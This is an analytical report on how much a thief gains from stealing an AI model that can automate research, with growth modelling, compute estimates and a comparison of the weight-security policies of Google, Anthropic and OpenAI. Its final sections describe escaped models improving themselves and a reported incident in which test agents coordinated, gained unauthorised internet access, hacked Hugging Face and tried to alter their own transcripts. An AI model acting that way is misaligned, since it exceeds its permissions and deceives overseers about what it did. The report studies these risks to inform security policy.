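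A much larger workforce also doesn't make every kind of work faster. Ho and Whitfill object that in the standard growth equation, enough researchers could achieve unlimited progress in five minutes. They describe an alternative model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the current software level limits how much progress additional research effort can produce at any moment. Each doubling of the workforce helps less than the last until the software has advanced. Ho and Whitfill accept that this deals with the problem but warn that the model is harder to estimate. Chan and colleagues, citing Trammell's 2026 paper, agree that the usual equation may not apply to extremely large amounts of research labour.

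This kind of limit would weaken the first burst of acceleration most, because that is when the workforce grows furthest ahead of the software. Long training runs have a similar effect. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that training time and limited computing power would slow progress, but plausible workarounds exist. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and using methods that need less training. They say there is no direct evidence on how far either could go.

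### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI systems already help research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They do not assume full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. By their account, the product of three numbers must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating in this way.

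The first number is the return to research effort, which they put at roughly 1 because software efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. The second is the extra research effort a developer gets from each additional index point. The third is the number of index points gained for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, about 6.5. Nobody has measured the second number properly, so they calculate how large it must be for automated research to compound. Each index point has to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5).

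For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out at 9 per cent a point, well below 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, which would make the true figure lower.

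This is the most direct evidence that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but it is an average over more than a year of rapid change. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and if the second came with the last four points, the recent rate was already above 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has been growing and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

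The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on software efficiency tripling each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer Epoch AI estimate of a tenfold yearly improvement, which includes all parts of development. Changing only that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that they estimate for Anthropic. Research inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

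An experiment by the evaluation organisation METR points towards weaker feedback. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared their progress with what human labour would achieve for the same money. The agents found cheap improvements at first but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' results came from a single run on one small problem, so they are weak evidence of how today's best models would do on a leading developer's research.

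More recent evidence suggests that AI has at least sped up AI progress. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR report that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably with help from the company's internal AI systems. But the doubling could be a one-time gain, and one comparison of two periods is not enough to tell whether the speed-up is compounding.

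The acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think AI systems could get rapidly better at optimising software, where they can check results automatically, without improving as fast at work that needs judgement. A thief's advantage in AI research could then compound while its economic or military value grew much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system might still make a discovery, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that led to broader progress.

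### Evidence from developers, none from thieves

These studies cover whole research fields or companies that develop their own models. The companies expanded their computing power several-fold a year and had staff who knew how their models worked. No study has observed a thief trying to build on a stolen research model. An estimate of *r* from OpenAI's growth is therefore weak evidence about an organisation whose stock of chips is fixed and whose researchers have never trained a leading model. Any shortage of chips for experiments would probably affect such a thief more than the developers studied.

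Some proposed experiments would help fill the gap. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that using AI systems in place of human staff would make such trials cheaper. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. A trial in which AI systems worked with a small budget would most closely match a thief's position, especially if they had no access to the developer's code, data or staff.

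## What a thief needs besides the weights

To do research with a stolen model, a thief also needs a large number of chips to run it, software that lets the model carry out experiments, and someone to decide what it should work on. The thief's progress therefore depends on which of these it already has.

### From a file to a research programme

A thief first needs chips to run the model. The size of the automated workforce depends on how many chips the thief has, and running even one copy takes a minimum number. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading a two-terabyte model takes 25 of them. One loaded copy can then handle many tasks at once.

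The AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and eventually for training a successor. A chip running an experiment cannot run an AI researcher at the same time, so a thief has to divide its chips between the two.

Developers also give their models tools for starting training runs, reading the results, keeping notes and handing parts of a job to other copies. Google DeepMind has argued that acceleration comes from the model and its tools together. A thief who copies only the weights has to rebuild the tools. But a model that can do the work of AI engineers can write much of its own tooling, so missing tools should matter less for a research-automating model than for any other.

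A thief may also lack the data (text, code and practice tasks) that the owner would use to train the next model, but the stolen model can produce some of it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, suggests that Chinese companies could also transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller and cheaper models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek has already distilled its own R1 into smaller models. A thief could run more copies of a smaller model on the same chips, though it would probably be less capable.

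Finally, the thief needs staff who can get the model running on unfamiliar machines and, until automation is complete, judge which results are worth pursuing. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little about how the owner built the model beyond its architecture, unless the developer trained it on internal documents, in which case a thief might extract trade secrets by asking the model for them. Good staff also tend to go where they can use more chips. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American laboratories attract many Chinese researchers with higher pay and access to much more computing power.

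A research-automating model can at least partly make up for a thief's lack of tools, data and staff. It can't make chips, so computing power is likely to be the main limit on what a thief can do with the model.

### Growth with fewer chips

The growth equation extends easily to a thief with fewer chips. Let *C* be the thief's computing power as a share of the owner's. With full automation, the research workforce is proportional to both the number of chips and the software level, so the equation becomes:

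growth rate of A = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

For the owner, *C* is 1. If the thief has a fifth of the owner's computing power and λ is 0.75, then *C*^λ is 0.30. At any given software level, the thief progresses at 30 per cent of the owner's pace, so it takes 3.3 times as long to follow the same path.

The table assumes that the theft leaves both sides at the same software level, where the owner's growth rate is 2 a year. As before, β is 0.5 when *r* is 1.5 and 1 when *r* is 0.75. The last two columns give the owner's software level one year after the theft as a multiple of the thief's.

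| Thief's share of the owner's computing power | Thief's pace relative to the owner's | Owner's lead, *r* = 1.5 | Owner's lead, *r* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One half | 0.59 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| One fifth | 0.30 | 8.4 | 2.9 |
| One ninth | 0.19 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

These figures cover software alone. An owner with five times the chips and 8.4 times the software level could run about 42 times as many AI researchers.

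Compounding brings a thief to dangerous capabilities sooner, but it also leaves the thief further behind the owner, because it speeds up the owner more. If *r* is 0.75, a thief with a fifth of the owner's chips needs 5.2 years to raise its software level tenfold, while the owner needs about 19 months. If *r* is 1.5, the thief needs 2.9 years and the owner about 10 months.

Whether compounding makes a theft worse depends on which harm one fears. Compounding brings forward the date when the thief could design a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so it makes the theft worse for anyone worried about those attacks. Someone worried about losing a lead could find compounding reassuring if the owner has more chips than the thief. Parrack (2026) makes a related argument about national competition in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack puts the American advantage over China in AI computing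 power at about nine to one and considers this more important than a research lead of a few months, because better AI turns extra chips into more researchers and more parallel experiments.

It is also unclear how much a lead is worth. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether winning a race to human-level AI would let the winner completely dominate the losers. If it would not, the losers could still catch up eventually, and what the thief can do with the model would be a greater concern than the lead.

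A gap between unequal sides widens even when *r* is below 1. With a fifth of the chips and an *r* of 0.75, the thief is 2.9 times behind after one year and 8.9 times behind after three, and the gap approaches a limit of 125 times in the long run. With an *r* of 1.5, the gap has no limit, at least until the formula breaks down. The gain from theft still fades when *r* is 0.75, because it is measured against what the thief would have had without stealing.

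The value of a theft also depends less on *r* when the thief has fewer chips, at least in the first year. Such a thief does so little research in that time that it hardly matters whether the research compounds. Suppose the theft doubles the thief's software level. If the thief has as many chips as the owner, the twofold advantage over having stolen nothing grows to 3.6-fold after a year when *r* is 1.5, and shrinks to 1.6-fold when *r* is 0.75. With a fifth as many chips, the advantage after a year is 2.2-fold when *r* is 1.5 and 1.8-fold when *r* is 0.75.

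Such a thief can still save a lot of time. If the stolen model represents six months of the owner's progress, a thief with a fifth of the chips would have needed 20 months to make the same progress alone, whatever the value of *r*. The owner then needs between eight and nine months to get six months ahead again.

All of this assumes that both sides spend the same share of their chips on research, that neither learns from the other after the theft and that nothing else limits progress. A shortage of experiments would narrow the gap. Ho and Whitfill considered a case in which computing power for experiments makes up two thirds of what goes into research. In that case, an *r* of 1.5 falls to 0.5, and the owner's lead after a year falls from 8.4 to 2.9 because better software does less to speed up further research.

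### Criminals, states and rival developers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, counting research, training and running models for customers. The world total was equivalent to around 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was two to three million.

A criminal group could not come close to that. Even if it had 1,000 H100s, a generous assumption, it would have about 1/2,500 of OpenAI's stock. With λ at 0.75, its research would run about 350 times more slowly than OpenAI's, so it would need about a year to make one day of OpenAI's progress. The ability to automate AI research is therefore close to useless to such a group.

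Unlike automating AI research, using the model's other abilities for a single attack takes few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Criminals can already do this with a free model, but stealing a better one might let them break into harder targets.

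Criminals could also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay more than $100 million for them, but has doubts about whether they would be worth it. The buyer's computing power would then limit how much research the model could do. So even if the most likely thief has few chips, a developer can't assume that the model's ability to automate research is safe from misuse.

A state with large data centres could run the stolen model to automate AI research. Most of the literature discusses the case of China. The ChinaTalk article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a 2026 estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The total includes roughly 460,000 that Chinese buyers obtained legally from foreign companies, 452,000 that smugglers brought in and 904,000 from Chinese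 manufacturers. The largest and least certain part is the little over a million that Chinese users can access through data centres abroad.

A companion article in ChinaTalk reached almost the same total by estimating how much computing China's AI services and training runs require. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the article's total depends on assuming that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any moment. The known workloads require at least about 558,000 H100-equivalents. The total would be 5.6 million if 10 per cent of chips were busy, or 1.9 million if 30 per cent were.

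On paper, all of China has about as much AI computing power as OpenAI alone. If the Chinese government pooled every chip, it might run a stolen model on the same scale as the model's owner, and *r* would then matter a great deal. But it would have to take the chips from their users, and more than a third of them are in foreign data centres, where a thief would be putting the stolen file on other companies' machines. Parrack treats the possibility that China pools its chips while the United States does not as an objection to relying on the American advantage.

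China's chips are better suited to running a stolen model than to training its successor. Copies of a model can run in separate buildings, while a large training run is easier on one big site. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found that one of China's largest AI data centres has less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect the Chinese site to stay far behind until at least 2028. ChinaTalk's second article estimates that China needs only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and research, but notes that this work requires the best chips, which are scarce. A state that stole a model would skip one training run, but it would still have to train each new model that the stolen one designed.

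A rival developer is the best prepared of these thieves in every respect except chips. It has engineers who train large models every day, and its own data and tools to use with a stolen model. If China's five largest AI developers split all of the country's 2.8 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have about 560,000, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of OpenAI's stock. The real figure is lower because many others use those chips too. The one-fifth row of the table is therefore a fairly generous estimate for a large Chinese developer that steals a model from OpenAI and gets no help from its government.

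Using a stolen model for research also suits a company that has to hide the theft. Banerjee points out that the owner could train a model to react to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on a suspicious product. This test could expose a rival that sold access to the model, but not one that used it only for internal research. A competitor in the owner's country with a similar number of chips would have the most to gain if *r* were high, although it would also be within reach of the owner's courts.

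### What a thief could get without stealing

Stolen weights are useful to a thief only to the extent that they improve on the best alternative, and the simplest alternative is to download a free model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

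The lag depends on the ability. Epoch AI found an average of four months on its general capabilities index for the first part of 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, gives four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

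Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models?*, which analyzed 17 benchmarks some time after January 2025, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. None of these figures measures the ability to automate AI research, so the lag in that ability, which matters most here, is unknown and could well be longer than three months.

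Even so, a theft is worth much less to someone with few chips if free models are only a short time behind the owner's. Suppose the lag is three months, and a thief with a fifth of the owner's chips steals the latest released model and starts improving it. The free models overtake the thief's after 4.3 months, whatever the value of *r*, and from then on the thief would do better to download the free model. With a lag of six months, the stolen model stays ahead for 8.6 months. A thief keeps its advantage indefinitely only if it can improve the model as fast as the owner does.

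This calculation assumes a constant lag, which automated research might change. The makers of open-weight models have fewer chips than the leading developers, so they too would fall behind if AI did the research, and a stolen model would stay ahead of the free ones for longer. Developers might also stop releasing free models. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

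Distillation is another alternative, though it is unlawful when it breaks the terms of use. It requires a model's answers but not its weights. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. According to the agencies, the companies reached the models partly through a grey market of intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and saved time and money in training their own.

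The accused include Moonshot, the maker of the leading open-weight model. The agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The agencies don't say in the advisory how much longer the lag would have been without distillation, but if distillation helps keep the lag short, blocking it would make stolen weights more valuable. The agencies want American companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A company that succeeds at this without improving the security of its weights gives its rivals a stronger reason to steal them.

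Paying customers can also use a released model to do research directly. According to the same advisory, MiniMax, one of the six companies, used Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code for its own software development. Unlike with stolen weights, the owner can close the account, monitor what the customer does or instruct the model to refuse. But for a rival that mainly wants a capable assistant for its engineers, an account costs far less than a break-in.

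### Models that only their developers can use

These alternatives exist only for models available outside the company. A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. While the model stays internal, a rival can't buy access to it or distil it, and the published lag understates how far behind the rival is. Raschka compares open-weight models only with publicly available ones and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

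Stealing a developer's best internal model can give a thief much more than stealing its best released one. Suppose free models are three months behind the best released model, which is itself six months behind the best internal one. The six months are hypothetical, since developers don't publish a figure. A thief that takes the internal model gains nine months of the owner's progress instead of three. If software grows exponentially at a continuous rate of 2 a year, that improves the thief's software by a factor of 4.5 instead of 1.6. For the thief with a fifth of the chips, free models would take almost 13 months to catch up.

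Theft also makes it possible to distill a model that has no customers. The thief can query the model as often as its chips allow, and the owner cannot cut off access by blocking accounts. The Cipher Brief warns that this would let Chinese developers benefit from American research and investment despite chip export controls, and lists models that automate AI research among the most attractive targets.

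A developer has good reason to keep such a model to itself for a while. Customers who used it for AI research could become competitors, and serving them would take up chips that could run the developer's own experiments. If developers hold back their best research models, downloads, distillation and paid access will be worse substitutes for stealing the weights of those models than of any others. These models need protection from the day the developer starts using them, which may be long before any public launch.

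## How AI companies tie weight security to research automation

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a policy that ties security to what a model can do, and all three treat the ability to automate AI research as a reason for stronger protection. They differ on whether that ability calls for more protection than the ability to help with weapons or hacking, and on how far a company should commit itself if its competitors do not.

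### Thresholds and security levels

Google has thresholds for four kinds of model ability: helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with cyberattacks, manipulating people, and doing machine-learning research. At each main threshold, it recommends a security level for the weights. The levels share RAND's goals but don't adopt its lists of measures. Google also adds its own level, 2+, for more protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Such protections include background checks for staff with sensitive access, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response.

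In the April 2026 version of the framework, Google raised its recommendation for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to level 2+. It recommends higher levels at both of its research thresholds. It recommends level 3 once a model has helped make AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and level 4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. At level 4, a company might isolate the weights and strengthen its data centres, in addition to taking the level 3 measures.

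A model meets the level 3 condition only after it has accelerated progress. A thief could therefore steal the model under weaker protection in the months before the acceleration becomes clear. Google also sets earlier alert thresholds, which should give some warning.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) sets a threshold for automated research in any field where fast progress could upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times what they cost, or if AI has doubled the pace of progress and seems likely to accelerate it further. A model that did the work at three times the cost of human staff would meet Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

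Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 at this threshold. It recommends the same for models that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. For models that help people with basic training make known weapons, it asks only for precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

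OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either from a superhuman research agent or from a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

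OpenAI requires the same security standard at all three High thresholds. At any Critical threshold, further development must stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough. The High standard includes layered defences, strict limits on access, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, and independent audits. OpenAI refers to general standards such as ISO 27001 instead of RAND's levels, and does not name the strongest attacker that its controls should stop, so it is unclear whether the High standard is closer to SL2 or SL4.

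| | Google, April 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial research automation | Level 3 once AI progress has substantially accelerated | No separate threshold | High security standard |
| Full research automation | Level 4 | Roughly SL4 | Halt until OpenAI specifies Critical controls |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Level 2+ | Roughly SL4 for new weapons, less for known ones | Same as for research at both thresholds |
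| Cyberattacks | Level 2+ | No threshold | Same as for research at both thresholds |
| Manipulation | Level 2+ | No threshold | No threshold |
| How binding | Google may accept less if it judges that adequate | Recommendation to the whole industry | Company requirement, which OpenAI may relax if a rival has weaker safeguards |

Only Google ranks research automation above every other capability as a trigger for weight security. Anthropic puts the development of new biological and chemical weapons at the same level, and OpenAI treats its three risk categories alike.

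Google and Anthropic disagree less about weapons than the security levels they recommend suggest. Google's threshold concerns help for attackers with low to medium resources, while Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns help for well-resourced teams. Google has no separate threshold for a model that could help such a team invent a new weapon, so its framework does not show what security level Google would recommend for that model.

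### Why research automation gets more protection

Google considers who would benefit from stealing the weights, whether they could do it, and how well everyone else could defend themselves. It expects great damage if a model that can help people build weapons leaks, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. But it also expects the groups that would benefit most to lack the skill to steal well-protected weights. This reasoning is sound only if those groups have to steal the weights themselves. A more capable thief could sell or publish the weights, and the weapons-makers would then need no hacking skills.

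Google accepts that states with large resources might want a model that is useful for cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+ security because defenders can automate too and society can adapt, so it thinks higher security is probably not worth holding back innovation. It expects manipulation to do harm more slowly, which gives people time to respond.

Google thinks defence might fail altogether only in the case of research automation. It warns that at the upper threshold, a thief with enough computing power could quickly reach capabilities far beyond those at the other thresholds. This could be catastrophic, it says, if nobody can defend against rapidly improving, perhaps superhuman, AI systems controlled by hostile actors. It therefore recommends exceptional security, even if that substantially hinders innovation.

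The same drawback is a reason not to go beyond level 3 at the lower threshold. Google accepts that theft at this stage could have long-lasting effects on society's ability to govern AI. But it expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a company's workflows, so the weights alone would give a thief less. This argument is less plausible for a model that can rebuild its own tools, and Google does not repeat it when discussing full automation.

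Anthropic also argues that automating AI research could, alone, speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers in its policy would develop very quickly. OpenAI is more concerned with keeping control of its own systems, since capabilities might advance faster than it could identify and manage the risks. It requires High security for self-improvement partly so that large investments in safety and security are well under way before a model becomes Critical. Weight security is the only specific safeguard it lists for self-improvement at the High threshold, whereas for weapons and cyberattacks it also requires protections against misuse.

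These arguments can hold even if the gain from a theft does not compound. A thief with enough chips could still progress quickly as the gain faded, and Google's argument for level 4 would apply if that progress led to a catastrophic capability. A steady fivefold speed-up would also meet OpenAI's definition of Critical. Anthropic's second test comes closest to requiring compounding, but a model can also cross its threshold just by being able to replace the research staff.

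### What each company commits to

Google describes its levels as the minimum that the whole field should adopt. It thinks they would do little for society if only some developers followed them, and it repeats this point for level 4. If two companies have equally capable models and only one protects its weights well, a thief can steal from the other. The argument is weaker when one company is well ahead. If only that company has a model that can automate AI research, its security matters whatever its rivals do, because a thief can't get such a model anywhere else.

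The framework also lets Google continue with less than the recommended security level if it judges its security adequate, for example because its protection matches or exceeds what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, they could all stay at the same low level. Google may also accept less security if it thinks the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

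Anthropic once made a firmer promise. It added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and kept both in version 2.2 in May 2025. A model reached the lower threshold, called AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It then needed security at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) on Anthropic's own scale. According to Anthropic (2026), the company also had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. A model reached the upper threshold if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it then needed stronger safeguards than ASL-3.

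Version 2.2 also dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the dangers at the lower research threshold generally did not depend on stolen weights. It was more concerned that AI systems might sabotage work inside the company. Google recommends level 3, which includes protection against insiders, for models that have begun to speed up research. The two companies thus disagreed about how much the theft of weights matters before research is fully automated.

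Version 3.0 replaced this approach in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, and says it cannot follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic also dropped the lists of controls for future models. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that its model is safe, and estimates that this would probably require SL4.

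For automated research, Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development work, and publish reports on its risks with at least one outside review. The plan does not promise to reach SL4. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the security projects had begun. For new biological and chemical weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

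Two conditional promises do go further, but only models that can automate AI research trigger them. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. This promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying if necessary. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. The first may be especially hard to establish because competitors usually keep their best internal models secret.

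OpenAI's wording is the firmest, since it requires controls at High and a halt at Critical. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes conditions for halting development among the features it compares, so a halt is not unusual in principle. But OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. It would have to judge that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

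Google and OpenAI apply their security conditions during development as well as at release, which matters for a research model that its developer uses only internally. However, Google does not require its full capability assessment until a model's first external release, with exceptions for low-risk releases, so an internal model could cross a research threshold before it is fully assessed. Google reduces this risk by testing versions of a model during development and monitoring how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater research-automation risks than those it has already analysed.

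### A hacking model at the Critical threshold

The first model that OpenAI rated Critical reached that level through its hacking ability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it was still developing. It strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

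OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release and launched the model two days later. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the steps it took to secure Astra internally included stricter isolation and encrypted checkpoints (saved copies of the weights).

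OpenAI halted only part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, and a longer delay to the largest planned training run. Smaller runs continued under tighter controls, and the largest restarted on 28 August. OpenAI worked out many of the stronger requirements during those weeks, although its framework had called for a halt until they existed.

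OpenAI added the new controls mainly to stop its own models from getting out, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Some of the controls also make weight theft harder. For example, an intruder has fewer ways to send a large file out of a training system that is cut off from the internet. But OpenAI did not say whether the controls would stop a determined state, so Astra's rating does not show what security the company would consider adequate for a model that can automate AI research.

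Astra shows that hacking ability can reach the top threshold before research automation does. If OpenAI had reserved its strongest controls for research automation, the hacking results would not have triggered them. Under Google's framework, a model with Astra's hacking ability would call for level 2+ unless it also crossed a research threshold.

OpenAI may not keep treating the three categories equally. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. In late September, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

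### No requirement for SL5

None of the three companies asks for SL5. Google's highest recommendation is level 4, Anthropic's is roughly SL4, and OpenAI has not published a standard for Critical models that can be placed on RAND's scale.

Anthropic's security goal for models that can automate AI research could require more than SL4. It wants developers to argue convincingly that stolen weights would not make any team, even one backed by a top-tier state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. A state might well make stealing such a model a top priority, and SL4 is not designed to withstand that kind of operation.

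Anthropic bases its security requirement on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so developers within the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If the most capable states stayed outside, the requirement would move towards SL5. Anthropic's security research projects are meant to explore unprecedented protection against the world's best-resourced attackers, but the company has not promised to achieve that protection by the time a model can automate research.

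## Arguments for and against making research automation the deciding threshold

None of the three companies makes research automation the only trigger for its strongest security. The case for such a rule comes mostly from researchers, essayists and security engineers. It is fairly easy to argue that a model that can automate AI research deserves the strongest protection, but much harder to argue that no other model does, and most of the reasons people give support only the first claim.

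### One theft that leads to others

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that an adversary could match decades of work by stealing a single file. He also warned that any new weapons of mass destruction invented by superhuman AI would quickly spread to dozens of rogue states. Google and Anthropic use a more cautious version of this argument in their policies. A thief with a research-automating model can try to build whichever dangerous ability it wants, rather than being limited to one field, as it would be with a model that is good only at biology.

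Building that ability takes time, though, while a model that can already design a weapon is dangerous on the day of the theft. The delay depends on how much better the thief's software has to get. In the worked example, where software initially grows at a rate of 2 a year, a thief with as many chips as the owner improves its software about 5-fold in the first year if *r* is 0.75 and 16-fold if *r* is 1.5. For a thief with a fifth as many chips as the owner, the improvements are 1.7-fold and 1.9-fold, respectively.

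If the weapon requires software eight times as good as the stolen model's, the well-equipped thief succeeds within a year only if the gain compounds. If three times as good is enough, that thief succeeds within a year whether or not the gain compounds, and the thief with fewer chips fails either way. The argument therefore depends on the thief's chips at least as much as on compounding. Physical work could add further delay. Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI systems might not speed up technology much, because it takes time to run experiments and set up a supply of specialised materials.

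### Models that improve after they leave

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model able to automate AI research could keep getting more dangerous after it is stolen, because thieves could use it to build stronger systems without recruiting skilled researchers. A model could also copy itself out of the company, acquire resources and improve itself for months or years before it became extremely dangerous. Clymer and colleagues therefore call the arrival of strong research ability a "natural deadline" for having safeguards ready. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government policy.

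They recommend that once AI agents do most of a developer's research, the developer should understand in detail how its AI systems' training and safety testing work, and should detect agents that misuse computing power. They ask for security against very well-resourced attackers only by the time AI agents can improve, within about a year and with little computing power and little human help, enough to be able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They say this may never happen, and that it need not coincide with research automation.

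Improvement of this kind doesn't have to compound, since a short burst is enough if the stolen model is already close to being dangerous. "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, so a thief might still need the resources of a large state.

The same point weakens the argument that an escaped model could gradually improve itself until it became dangerous. With only 1,000 H100 chips, it would need roughly 300 years to improve its software tenfold, even with *r* at 1.5. To become dangerous through its own research, it would need far more chips, which it might get by earning money, breaking into data centres or finding a powerful ally. Its hacking ability would probably matter more than its research ability, both for escaping and for acquiring chips.

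AI agents have already shown some of the necessary skills. According to Chan and colleagues' account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The incident supports strong containment for models that are good at hacking, whether or not they can automate research.

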